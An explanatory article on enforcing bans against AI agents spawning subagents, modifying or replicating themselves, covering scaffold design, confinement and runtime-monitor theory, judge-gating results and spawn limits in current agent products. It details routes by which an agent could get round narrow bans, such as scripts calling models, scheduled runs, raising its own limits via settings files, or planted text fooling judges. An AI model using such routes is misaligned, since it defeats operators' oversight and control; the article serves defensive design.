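# Enforcing bans on self-replication, self-modification and subagent spawning in AI agents

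## How a tool-using agent runs, and what the three bans forbid

An AI agent is a large language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop and connects to tools, so that the model's text output can change files, start programs and fetch web pages. Programmers give agents whole tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug in software. An agent that can run programs may also be able to start more agents, rewrite the files that steer its behaviour, or set up a copy of itself on another computer. Some operators, scientists and legislators want to forbid one or more of these actions.

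The operator can write a ban into the agent's instructions, which works only as far as the model follows them, or build the surrounding software so that the forbidden action fails whatever the model outputs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses both methods. Its coding product Claude Code adds a line to the standard instructions for one model, Claude Opus 5, telling it not to start further agents unless someone asks for them. In *Subagents in the SDK*, a manual for programmers, Anthropic warns that such a line "only steers Claude" and advises setting limits that the program enforces. Whether software can enforce such a ban on an untrusted program is an old question in computer security, and the answer depends heavily on exactly what the ban forbids.

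### The scaffold loop

The scaffold is the ordinary program that runs the model. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to fix a failing test in a software project, and the scaffold might offer the agent five tools: file-read, file-write, a shell (which runs any command a person could type at a terminal), web-fetch and spawn. The spawn tool starts a subagent, which is another model-driven loop, with its own context, that works on behalf of the first.

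1. The scaffold puts together the context, which is all the text the model will receive: standing instructions, a description of each tool, some facts about the working folder, and the user's request.
2. The scaffold sends the context to the model, usually over the network to the company that hosts it, and gets text back. Here the text is a tool call: the name "shell" and, as its argument, the command that runs the tests.
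3. The scaffold reads the tool call, checks it against any rules the operator has set, and runs the command.
4. The scaffold adds the command's output to the context, say one failure and a line number, and sends everything to the model again.
5. The next reply may call file-read, the one after that file-write, and then shell once more to repeat the tests. When a reply contains no tool call, the scaffold shows it to the user and the loop ends.

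Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* includes a sample session that does almost the same job in four turns. The agent runs the tests in the first turn, reads two files in the second, edits the code and runs the tests again in the third, and writes a closing message in the fourth.

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. It emits a structured request, and other software carries the request out. Enforcement by software is conceivable because a program that somebody else wrote and can change stands between the model's text and any effect on the world. If the operator has forbidden a tool, the scaffold skips step 3 and returns a rejection. The loop then continues, and Anthropic notes that the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. So if a ban closes one route and leaves others open, the model will try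 the others quite soon, even with no ill intent on anyone's part.

The scaffold also records less of what the agent does than the loop suggests. A shell command is a single tool call, but the program it starts can do thousands of things without making another. The scaffold can check only the text of the command, and the operating system controls what happens afterwards. Anthropic also runs its own versions of web search, web fetch and code execution on its servers, in a separate loop, and the operator's program usually receives no record of what ran until the response arrives. An operator who wants to check every such call beforehand has to leave those tools off and supply local ones. All five tools in the running example are local.

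It is less obvious what the agent consists of. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends the entire conversation with every request, so the server does not need to keep any state between requests. The parts that persist from one step to the next are a list of text in the scaffold's memory, some files on disk, and a model that serves many other users at the same time. Any rule about an agent copying or changing "itself" has to specify which of these it covers.

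### Narrow and broad bans

A spawn ban forbids an agent from starting subagents. A self-modification ban forbids it from changing what determines its own later behaviour, and a replication ban forbids it from setting up a working copy of itself elsewhere. Each ban can be read narrowly or broadly. A programmer can turn the narrow reading into a check on particular actions, but the broad reading is usually closer to what the people asking for the ban want.

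On a narrow reading, the spawn ban forbids the agent from calling the tool named spawn, which the operator can easily enforce by leaving the tool out. On a broad reading, it forbids any other model from working for the agent, however that comes about.

The narrow self-modification ban protects a list of files, such as those holding the standing instructions, the scaffold's settings and the scaffold's own code. The broad ban covers anything the agent does that alters how it will behave later. The list of protected files is long because current scaffolds take much of their behaviour from plain text files. Codex can read its base instructions from a file named in the user's settings. Claude Code watches certain folders for subagent definitions and, according to Anthropic's documentation, usually picks up a new or edited definition within seconds. Writing a file to one of those folders can therefore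 change which subagents the running agent can use.

The narrow and broad readings differ most for the ban on replication. The narrow ban forbids copying the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, to another machine. The example agent cannot break it, because the hosting company never sends the weights to the operator's computer. The broad ban forbids making any working copy of the agent. For the example agent, that takes only the scaffold, its files and a valid credential for the model. An operator could truthfully report that the weights are safe while a second copy of the agent runs elsewhere.

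Five borderline cases show how much turns on the choice.

| What the agent does | Under the narrow bans | Under the broad bans |
|---|---|---|
| Puts one separate question to a model, with a fresh context | Allowed, unless it uses the spawn tool | Breaks the spawn ban if a single answer counts as work |
| Schedules a new run of the scaffold for tonight | Allowed | Breaks the spawn ban, and the replication ban too if a copy runs on another machine |
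| Writes and runs a script that calls a model | Allowed | Breaks the spawn ban if the model does part of the agent's job |
| Leaves a note for its own later session | Breaks the self-modification ban only if the file is on the list | Breaks the self-modification ban |
| Asks another person's agent for help | Allowed | Breaks the spawn ban as worded, although the agent started nothing |

Every step of the ordinary loop is a new request to the model, and a separate question differs only in that it does not continue the existing conversation. Scaffolds also make such separate requests for their own housekeeping. Bolin recounts that when a conversation grew too long, an early version of Codex had the model summarise it and carried on from the summary. A ban on every extra model call would forbid that as well. A usable rule has to specify who caused the call and whether the reply can lead to further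 tool calls. If the reply cannot, there is no loop and so, strictly, no subagent.

The agent that scheduled tonight's run may have finished before the run starts, so the run would not count toward a limit on how many subagents run at once. The agent has still arranged for more model-driven work without approval.

Whether the script is testing or delegation depends on what the agent does with the model's reply. If the project under repair is a chatbot, its tests call a model, and the agent can't do its job without running them. The same command and network request could also be used to delegate work. Delegating through a script is not unusual. Anthropic offers a tool for jobs that need dozens to hundreds of agents, which moves their coordination into a script that runs outside the conversation.

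The note is the most ordinary of the five. Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every conversation, as Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains, and a line there saying that the tests need a running database would help the next session. The broad self-modification ban forbids writing this line. Taken literally, it also forbids the task itself, because a later session will read the repaired code and act on it. A broad ban therefore has to separate the files that the scaffold loads as instructions from those that the agent merely comes across. The scaffold can distinguish them, but both reach the model as text and can influence what it does.

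The other person's agent has its own owner, permissions and scaffold, and its owner was free to have it ignore the request. Nobody would call it spawning if the example agent had asked a human colleague. Still, an operator who wants to know how many models are working on a job, or to stop them all, has lost track of one. The operator's software can control only whether the message goes out here.

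So the narrow bans permit nearly all of this. The broad bans forbid it, but applying them requires facts that no single tool call reveals, such as the purpose of a request or what a stranger's software does with a message.

### Why operators want the bans, and what they give up

Cost is the most obvious reason to restrict subagents. Each one makes its own paid requests to the model and can start more subagents, so "one prompt can grow into a tree of agents", as Anthropic puts it. The company's software therefore lets operators cap the depth of the tree, the number of agents running at once and the total spending.

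Subagents also reduce accountability. Only a subagent's final message returns to the agent that started it, and that agent may shorten the message further before a person reads it. A separate transcript records the individual steps, but someone has to check it. Stopping an agent is also harder, because a person who ends the main loop generally means to end everything the agent started, but this does not stop a run scheduled for later or a copy on another machine.

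However, subagents are now a standard and useful feature. Anthropic recommends them for reading dozens of files and returning a summary, for making independent repairs in parallel, and for reviewing code without the assumptions of the conversation that produced it. They can also make an agent safer. A reviewing subagent can be given only reading tools, whereas under a spawn ban the main agent has to do the review itself and may also have shell access. How much a ban matters depends on the job. Anthropic advises against subagents for small tasks and for steps that depend on one another, and repairing one failing test usually fits both descriptions. A ban would be a serious handicap in auditing a large code base.

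### The public calls for a ban

The best-known public calls for bans concern self-copying and self-improvement rather than subagents. The most influential wording came from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among leading scientists from several countries. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any system that can copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve the step and help with it. This covers exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". IDAIS lists Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao among the signatories.

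The wording is broad. It covers what a system can do as well as what it does. A scaffold that closes every route could satisfy the demand, but only if "system" includes the scaffold as well as the model. The wording also requires human assistance in addition to approval, so a permission ticked once in a settings menu would hardly be enough. The signatories probably had new models in mind, but a subagent that runs on the same model certainly has similar abilities, so an unapproved subagent might already violate the wording if it is read literally.

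Later texts changed the wording. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025 and has more than 300 prominent supporters. Its organisers give as one possible red line a prohibition on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This version drops the earlier mention of human assistance and adds the word "significantly". The organisers state that the campaign endorses no specific red line, so its supporters should not be counted as backers of a replication ban. The World Economic Forum (2025) likewise gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a line that AI systems must not cross.

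*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is stricter. Its endorsers, who range from Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon, hold that nobody should design an AI system that can replicate itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. The declaration makes no exception for replication that humans approve. How much this forbids depends on whether replication is read narrowly or broadly, because hardly any hosted agent can copy its own weights, but many agents with a shell and a credential could in principle install a second scaffold.

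During 2026 attention shifted towards self-improvement. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) opposes fully automated, recursive self-improvement only when it proceeds "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". In the United States, Representative Ro Khanna announced a bill in September that comes closer to a self-modification ban for agents. According to a summary Khanna gave to CNBC, reported in Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the bill would prohibit models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves. Employees who disable such controls would face criminal penalties.

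The Beijing signatories also wrote that developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous tests, "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". Noema's later appeal, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, proposes that developers make that case to their national authorities. Proving compliance with the narrow spawn ban is simple, because an agent without a spawn tool cannot call one. But a proof that no other model ever works on the agent's behalf would have to cover the shell, the network and everyone who reads what the agent writes.

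## The confinement problem and which bans a monitor can enforce

Decades before AI agents existed, computer scientists were trying to block every way an untrusted program could leak information. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run someone else's program so that it can pass information only to its caller.

### Lampson's rules

Lampson describes three parties: a customer, a program called the service that the customer runs on private data, and the service's owner, who might like to see those data. For example, a firm might run its payroll through a rented tax program. If the program calculates the tax wrongly, the firm has the wrong figures as evidence, but if it leaks the payroll to its owner, the firm will generally never find out. For the example agent, the operator is the customer, the agent is the service, and any outside person or model that could receive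 what the agent passes on is in the owner's position.

Lampson gives seven examples of leaks and sorts the channels they use into three classes.

| Class of channel | Lampson's examples | Counterpart for the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage that one program can write and another can read | Memory that lasts between calls, a permanent or temporary file, a message to the owner's program, the lock on a shared file | A note for a later session, a file in a shared folder |
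| Legitimate channels, which the service needs for its work | The bill for the service | A permitted web request |
| Covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information | The load that the service puts on the machine | The timing of the agent's requests |

Total isolation is the simplest rule that stops all of these leaks. Under this rule, a confined program keeps no memory between calls and calls no other program. Lampson rejects it as impractical because even a routine request to the operating system counts as a call. A hosted agent could not run under total isolation, because each step of its loop is a request to the company that runs the model.

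Lampson's replacement is a rule of transitivity. A confined program may call a program that the customer trusts not to leak or help with a leak, but any other program it calls must be confined too.

A subagent usually runs on the same model as the agent that started it, so an operator who does not trust the agent has no reason to trust the subagent. Lampson's rule allows the subagent to run only if it is also prevented from leaking information. For example, if the agent may not reach the network, neither may the subagent. Confinement therefore does not require a ban on spawning, although ten confined subagents may still cost a great deal and be hard to supervise.

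Confinement would serve much of the broad ban's purpose. It forbids calls to any program that is neither trusted nor confined, so an agent could not ask a stranger's agent for help with a job. However, the operator would also have to restrict every other message to the outside. The operator must trust the hosting company in any case, because the scaffold sends it the whole context at every step.

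Lampson adds a principle called masking, which lets the caller determine everything the confined program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For a legitimate channel such as the bill, the caller can calculate the amount in advance from the owner's published prices, and the service can refuse the job. For covert channels, the operating system has to make the program's behaviour match what the caller specified, for example by slowing it down. Since this can take a lot of computing resources, Lampson also allows the caller to accept a small leak and limit its rate, which requires an estimate of the channel's capacity. An operator could mask web-fetch by fixing the list of pages beforehand, which would suit an agent that needs one manual but not one that has to search for the cause of an unfamiliar error.

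Masking works only on channels that somebody has found, and Lampson thought there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" even in a moderately complex system.

### The reference monitor

A rule of this sort needs a component that applies it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described one for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. The panel behind the study assumed that one of those people was malicious and could write and run any program. It proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program may use. Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism:

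1. It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the checks can switch them off.
2. It must always be invoked. If some software runs without the checks, that software becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other requirements itself.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied the requirements to a computer of the time, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but lifted this restriction while the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify.

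The example agent's scaffold has a similar gap. Its check in step 3 covers every tool call, but not the actions of programs that a shell command starts. The check is also not tamper-proof if those programs can write to the scaffold's files. The operator can prevent this tampering by running shell commands under an account or in a sandbox that has no access to those files.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) advises designers to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so that anything nobody thought of is forbidden by default. A spawn ban written as a list of forbidden commands goes against this advice, because any command missing from the list gets through. The paper also calls for complete mediation, which means the system must check every access to every object. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a later digest, calls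 this principle the core of access control today.

Testing alone cannot show that a monitor meets these demands. Anderson observed that teams hired to break into systems had so far always succeeded, and that even a failed attempt would not show whether the system was secure. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, which one can prove only by anticipating every possible threat.

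### Counting subagents

Even a perfect reference monitor can enforce only certain kinds of rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which ones for monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor can base its decision only on what has happened so far in the current run, not on what the program will do later or would have done with other inputs.

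Write σ for a run, meaning the sequence of steps the program takes, and p(σ) for the statement that the run is acceptable. A monitor can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

1. The policy judges each run by itself. A program satisfies it exactly when p(σ) is true of every run σ the program can produce.
2. If p is false of a finite run, it is false of every continuation. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will make up for it.
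3. If p is false of a run, it is already false of some finite beginning of that run, which gives the monitor a point at which to step in.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, such as "The agent never calls the spawn tool." "Every subagent eventually reports back" is not a safety property, because a subagent might still report no matter how long it has been silent.

A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties either. "Every subagent reports back within ten minutes" is violated at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot stop the clock or force a report. Schneider gives the example of a limit on how long a user may wait for a resource. If the limit is counted in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider later showed in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* that Schneider's conditions,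 even with the added requirement that p be computable for finite runs, admit policies that no monitor can enforce, so the conditions are only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce.

Schneider writes enforceable policies as security automata. An automaton keeps some state, reads each step before it happens, and rejects the step if no transition covers it. The narrow spawn ban needs a single number, the count of subagents now running:

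```
state:  live = 0

Spawn and live < N       →  live := live + 1
End and live > 0         →  live := live − 1
neither Spawn nor End    →  no change
```

Spawn means a call to the spawn tool, and End means that a subagent has finished. With N = 2, the sequence Spawn, Spawn, End, Spawn takes the count to 1, 2, 1 and 2. A further Spawn matches no line, so the monitor halts the agent. With N = 0, no Spawn matches, so the limit is a ban. Most scaffolds refuse the call and let the agent continue, which differs slightly from this model, but Schneider found that allowing this response does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

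A ban (N = 0) is easier to enforce correctly than a limit (N above zero) because the monitor doesn't have to track when subagents finish. With a limit, the count is correct only if the agent cannot produce a false End, so the scaffold has to detect directly that a subagent has finished. An operator who wants to cap the total number of subagents can change the second line so that an End leaves the count unchanged.

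*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to tool-using agents, whose actions often cannot be undone. Ray's monitor, a gate, must decide before each action and must never interfere with a run that obeys the policy. Such a gate can enforce exactly those safety properties whose acceptable histories it can recognise with the memory and facts available to it. It cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", but a monitor that could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived could.

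Ray also asks whether a program can determine in advance if a set of rules would ever block anything. A program can do this for caps that compare separate counters, which only go up, with fixed numbers. No program can do it in general once the rules may use two unlimited counters that also go down. The count of live subagents also goes down, but it never exceeds N, so it has only N + 1 possible values and the check remains possible.

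### Why the broad ban is harder

Whether the automaton enforces the ban depends on how Spawn is defined. Schneider's example is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. He warns that it works only if the definition of sending covers every way to send, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". For the narrow spawn ban, the definition is complete because the ban forbids only calls to the spawn tool. The broad ban would need a definition that also covers scripts that call a model, scheduled runs and requests to other people's agents.

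The shell makes such a definition hard to write. *Tether* (2026) compares two versions of a rule against uploading a file copied from a confidential one. The rule can refer to writing and copying directly when the agent has a separate tool for each, but when the agent has only a general shell, each event is a line of command text and the rule can only identify those actions approximately.

Better analysis of the command does not solve the problem in general. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever perform a given kind of action. For spawning, given any program Q that starts no agents, one can build a new program that runs Q to the end and then starts an agent. The new program starts an agent if and only if Q finishes. A procedure that could always predict spawning could therefore decide whether an arbitrary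 program ever finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can. For related reasons, no procedure can decide in general whether an access right can eventually leak to the wrong party.

Some bans can still be enforced despite the theorem, because many individual programs are easy to analyse and a monitor does not have to predict what a program will do. Hamlen and colleagues explain that execution monitors deal with undecidable policies by waiting until the forbidden event is about to happen. For example, an operating system can let a script run for an hour and block it when it tries to open a network connection.

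But the monitor must be able to recognise the event. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a monitor that lacks the computing power to apply a policy from one that cannot observe the events the policy refers to. The broad spawn ban is hard to enforce mainly because of the second problem. The operating system can detect a connection to a company that hosts models, but it cannot determine whether the script is testing a chatbot or delegating work, even if it waits longer.

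An operator can still enforce a stricter rule that uses only observable events, such as one that blocks every connection from the shell to outside machines. This prevents scripts from calling hosted models. The agent can still repair most failing tests, but not a test that needs a live reply from a chatbot. Schneider's result guarantees that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one. The strictest rule permits no runs at all, and each restriction added beyond the intended ban prevents some useful work.

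The alternative is to have another model judge the purpose of each action. Ray measured how often such judges can block harmless instructions, in a setting where the forbidden actions came from planted instructions rather than from spawning. Twenty-three judges scored 132 written instructions, 35 of which were attacks. When Ray set the judges' thresholds to miss at most 5% of attacks, every judge blocked everything, at least partly because the sample contained so few attacks. With a target of 10%, a judge that runs on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks and wrongly blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

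Ray then used judges to gate a working agent's calls, with 949 attempted attacks per condition. The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, but the reduction varied too much across the test suites to be statistically significant. The judges were small models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so better ones would probably block fewer calls.

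Ray found two further problems that stronger judges may not remove. In a paired comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, but 5 succeeded only with it, because a refusal changes what the agent tries next. Text planted where the judges could read it also raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes a similar weakness in more elaborate formal rules that use details of the agent's history, since an attacker may be able to write some of those details.

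The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that run-time monitors offer the best mix of practicality and proven improvement, but that their guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. It also finds that no current system reliably connects the safety of single actions to the safety of a whole task. The broad spawn ban needs that connection because whether an agent has delegated depends on the whole task.

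### Rules that compare several runs

The standard formal version of Lampson's goal that nothing leaks is noninterference, which is not a safety property. Noninterference requires that secret inputs not affect what an outsider can observe.

Suppose a project file holds a secret, either 0 or 1, and an outsider can see whether the agent fetches web page A or B. An agent that always fetches the same page leaks nothing. An agent that fetches A when the secret is 0 and B when it is 1 reveals the secret, but each of its two possible runs is identical to a run of an agent that always fetches that page. A monitor that judges one run at a time must therefore either let the leaking agent through or stop a harmless one.

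*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general theory. An ordinary property is a set P of acceptable runs, and a program whose set of possible runs is T satisfies it when every run in T is in P. A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable sets of runs, and the program satisfies it when T itself is in H. In one classic version of noninterference, T is acceptable if for every run t in T there is another run t′ in T that has no secret inputs and looks the same to the outsider. Whether t is acceptable therefore depends on whether t′ is possible, which a monitor watching t cannot determine.

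Removing runs can create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit at random. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but if only the runs that output the secret bit are kept, the output reveals it. Monitors work by cutting runs short, which cannot break a safety property but can break noninterference.

A monitor can enforce a stricter safety property here as well, such as Schneider's rule against sending anything after reading a file. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a similar monitor for agents. It tracks the set of tools the agent may use, removing certain tools when the agent reads untrusted material. Trusted inputs can add tools to the set. An operator could include the spawn tool among those removed, so an agent that has read a stranger's web page could not start subagents unless a later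 trusted input restored the tool. The agent would lose the tool even if the page was harmless.

Changing what a program receives sometimes works better than watching what it does. Hamlen and colleagues consider a file whose existence must stay secret from a program that can list the folder. No monitor can enforce this exactly, because it would have to determine how the program would have behaved without the file. Rewriting the program so that its folder listings omit the file solves the problem easily. A scaffold can do the same for an agent by leaving the secret out of the tool result.

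Enforcing the broad spawn ban also partly requires comparing runs, because whether a model's reply did some of the agent's work depends on what the agent would have done after a different reply. Even a perfect comparison would not settle whether the reply did any of that work, since the reply in a chatbot test also affects what the agent does next. The broad self-modification ban requires a similar comparison, between a later session that reads the agent's note and one that does not.

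### The 2026 argument for deterministic boundaries

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) apply the reference monitor to agents. They argue that training alone cannot guarantee that a model will distinguish its operator's commands from text that an attacker planted, so deterministic enforcement outside the model is necessary for security. They also argue that such enforcement is sufficient for authorization, meaning control over which actions the agent may carry out.

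The argument for the first claim is that commands and planted text reach the model in one stream, so the model can tell them apart only by their content, which an attacker can imitate. This is too strong as a theorem, because a model that treated all text as data would never mistake an attack for a command, although it would be useless. Bhattarai and Vu also give little attention in their proof to information that the attacker does not control. For example, the software that assembles the context can mark the operator's instructions with symbols that ordinary text cannot produce. The model would still have to learn to respect these marks, and nobody can currently prove that a trained model always will. The practical conclusion therefore holds, although Bhattarai and Vu have not shown that such a proof is impossible.

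Their second claim follows almost directly from what they mean by security. If a ban must never fail, the check has to refuse every forbidden action. An instruction that the model follows 95% of the time may be enough for an operator who only wants smaller bills.

The third claim rests on a component they call the Command Gate. The model proposes an action from a finite list, a program with no language model in it checks whether the policy allows that action, and other trusted software carries it out. Bhattarai and Vu prove that if the check is deterministic, correctly built and applied to every action, then no output of the model can cause an action that is off the list or that the policy denies. This conclusion follows almost directly from the conditions, which are essentially Anderson's requirements, and the theorem doesn't show how to meet them.

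For an agent with only file-read, file-write and web-fetch, the gate completely enforces the narrow spawn ban, provided that nothing else on the machine runs the files the agent writes. It does not enforce the broad ban, because the agent might use a permitted web request to ask for help. Bhattarai and Vu accept this kind of limit, claiming to prevent unauthorised actions but acknowledging that authorised ones can still do harm.

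The example agent also has a shell, and Bhattarai and Vu state that the list of actions cannot include "unbounded, free-form execution". Yet running the project's tests executes code the agent has just edited, and that code could do almost anything. The gate can approve "run the tests" as a single action, but it cannot control what the tests do.

Bhattarai and Vu propose standards for judging such a system but report no results against them. On tests with planted instructions, the gate should let through no forbidden tool call. It should wrongly block fewer than 5% of actions in normal use, reduce task success by less than 10%, and typically decide within 50 milliseconds. These targets seem realistic for a rule about tool names, which takes a simple lookup. They seem much harder to meet for a rule about purpose, judging by Ray's figures. An operator who lets the agent keep the shell needs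 a second monitor where the operating system starts programs and opens connections.

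## Spawn limits built into agent software

Agent software already counts subagents much as the spawn-counting automaton does, because every call to the spawn tool passes through the scaffold's code. But products count different things, so a limit of five allows five subagents in one product and several thousand in another.

### How a scaffold applies a limit

Suppose the operator of the example agent allows subagents two layers deep. The scaffold then has four jobs:

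1. When an agent calls the spawn tool, the scaffold creates the subagent and records its parent and its depth. The main agent is at depth 0, its subagents are at depth 1, and their subagents are at depth 2.
2. Before each request to the model, the scaffold compares the agent's depth with the limit. For an agent at depth 2, it leaves the spawn tool out of the context.
3. If an agent at depth 2 calls the tool anyway, the scaffold returns an error and starts nothing.
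4. When someone stops an agent, the scaffold uses its records to find that agent's descendants and stops them too.

The records are reliable only if agents cannot write them. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people usually message through chat apps. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, the host program records each subagent's parent, and agents cannot set the parent through the spawn tool's arguments. OpenAI's Responses API, which lets software call the company's models, puts each agent's lineage in its name. OpenAI's example, "/root/reviewer/tester", is the name of an agent at depth 2.

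The third job, returning an error when an agent at the limit tries to spawn, is what enforces the limit. Leaving the spawn tool off a model's list makes a call to it unlikely, but the model can still output the tool's name. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes both measures for Claude Code, where the spawn tool is called Agent. An ordinary subagent at the depth limit does not receive the tool. A fork, which is a subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation so far, keeps its parent's exact list of tools, so Claude Code relies on the error alone to stop a fork at the limit from spawning.

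If two agents call the spawn tool at the same moment while five of six places are taken, a program that checks the count and raises it in separate steps could read five both times and end up with seven subagents. To prevent this, the program has to do both in one indivisible step. An early change to Codex's source code, *feat: cap number of agents*, keeps the count in an atomic variable, a type that supports such steps.

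Stopping a tree of agents raises a similar problem, because a subagent could start another just after the scaffold has listed that subagent's children. The scaffold should therefore refuse new spawns from the tree before it stops anything. In OpenClaw, cancelling an agent also cancels its descendants. Resetting a conversation cancels its unfinished subagents, and if any fail to stop, OpenClaw reports the failure and keeps the conversation so that the user can try again. The web sidebar of ChatGPT Work gives users less control. OpenAI notes that it shows what subagents are doing but has no button for stopping a single one.

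### Defaults in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw

The table gives the limits in each company's latest documentation, dated November 2026 for Claude Code, September for Codex and October for OpenClaw.

| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default depth | 3 layers | No depth setting listed | 5 layers (adjustable from 1 to 5) |
| Default cap on simultaneous subagents | 20 per session | One cap for the whole session; Codex chooses the number | 5 active children for each agent session (adjustable from 1 to 20) |
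| Where the operator changes the limits | Environment variables, which a settings file can set | A settings file for the user or the project | A configuration file |
| How to deny spawning altogether | Deny the Agent tool in the permission settings | Set `agents.enabled` to false | Remove the spawn tool through the tool policy |

In all three products, whoever controls the settings can change the limits. An agent that can write to the settings files might raise its own limit, which is a self-modification problem. In OpenClaw, a change to the depth limit also applies to existing sessions, so an operator can take the spawn tool away from running subagents by lowering the limit, but raising it gives the tool back.

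Operators generally can't ban spawning by setting these limits to zero, so they have to remove the tool that spawns subagents. Claude Code accepts only positive whole numbers for its cap on simultaneous subagents. OpenClaw's depth limit starts at 1, which still lets the main agent spawn. OpenAI's Agents API, a service that runs whole agents for programmers, also requires a positive cap while delegation is on, and programmers turn delegation off with a separate setting.

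The defaults have also changed quickly. The early Codex change set a maximum depth of 1 and, according to its summary, "Max 12 sub-agents in total". A later change, *Add configurable agent spawn depth*, let users choose the depth. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* still listed a default depth of 1, allowed up to six open agent threads at once, and warned that a higher depth could lead to "repeated fan-out".

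By September the depth setting had disappeared from the documentation. It is also missing from OpenAI's *示例配置*, a Chinese edition of the sample settings file. OpenAI lists the thread cap's old name as still working but does not mention the old depth setting, so an existing `max_depth = 1` line may no longer have any effect. *这篇文档按一个真实场景来讲 Codex 的 MultiAgent V2*, a Chinese guide from May, reproduces the description of the spawn tool in Codex's newer multi-agent system. In that system, a spawned agent has the same tools as its parent and can start its own subagents.

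Until June 2026, Claude Code barred subagents from spawning their own subagents. Kno2gether, a website with guides to agent software, reported that version 2.1.172 allowed this nesting by default, up to a fixed limit of five layers. The limit is now three layers, and users can change it. Operators who had relied on the ban lost it through a software update. The rules for forks also loosened. Anthropic states that since version 2.1.302 Claude can start them in programmers' own applications without any configuration. Operators who need a particular limit should set it explicitly and test it again after each update.

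### Which caps bound the number of subagents

OpenClaw's defaults allow each agent session five active children and allow five layers below the main agent. If every agent above the last layer uses its full allowance, the number of active descendants is

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905.

With b children for each agent and d layers, the general formula is

b + b² + … + b^d = b(b^d − 1)/(b − 1), for b greater than 1.

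OpenClaw's third cap limits each agent session to eight executing children. It does not reduce this total, because a session with at most five active children never reaches eight. Each nested agent gets its own allowance, separate from the main agent's.

The figure of 3,905 takes only these two caps into account. In practice, something else, such as the machine's memory, the model provider's rate limits or the user's budget, would probably stop such a tree much earlier. The figure also assumes that parents stay active until their children finish, as OpenClaw's agents do when they combine their children's results before reporting upwards. If a parent could finish early, it would free its place while its children were still running, and the total could exceed 3,905.

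Small changes to the settings have large effects. A depth of 2 with five children per agent allows 30 descendants, and a depth of 5 with two children per agent allows 62. OpenClaw's highest settings, a depth of 5 with 20 children per agent, allow 3,368,420.

A cap that covers the whole session is much easier to reason about. With a limit of six, at most six subagents run at once, whether the main agent started all six or each one started the next. The Responses API works this way, allowing three active subagents across the entire tree by default, with no fixed limit on depth. The Agents API defaults to six, not counting the main agent.

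| Limits in force | Most subagents at once | Most subagents over a long session |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of 5 only | No limit, since one agent can have any number of children | No limit |
| Five active children for each agent only | No limit, since the layers can go on forever | No limit |
| Both of these | 3,905 | No limit |
| Six active subagents for the whole session | 6 | No limit |
| Twelve subagents ever started in the session | 12 | 12 |

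To limit how many agents run at once, an operator needs a single count that all of them share. A depth limit is still useful because it limits the number of summaries between a subagent and the person reading the result, and it stops a vague instruction to delegate from passing down through many layers.

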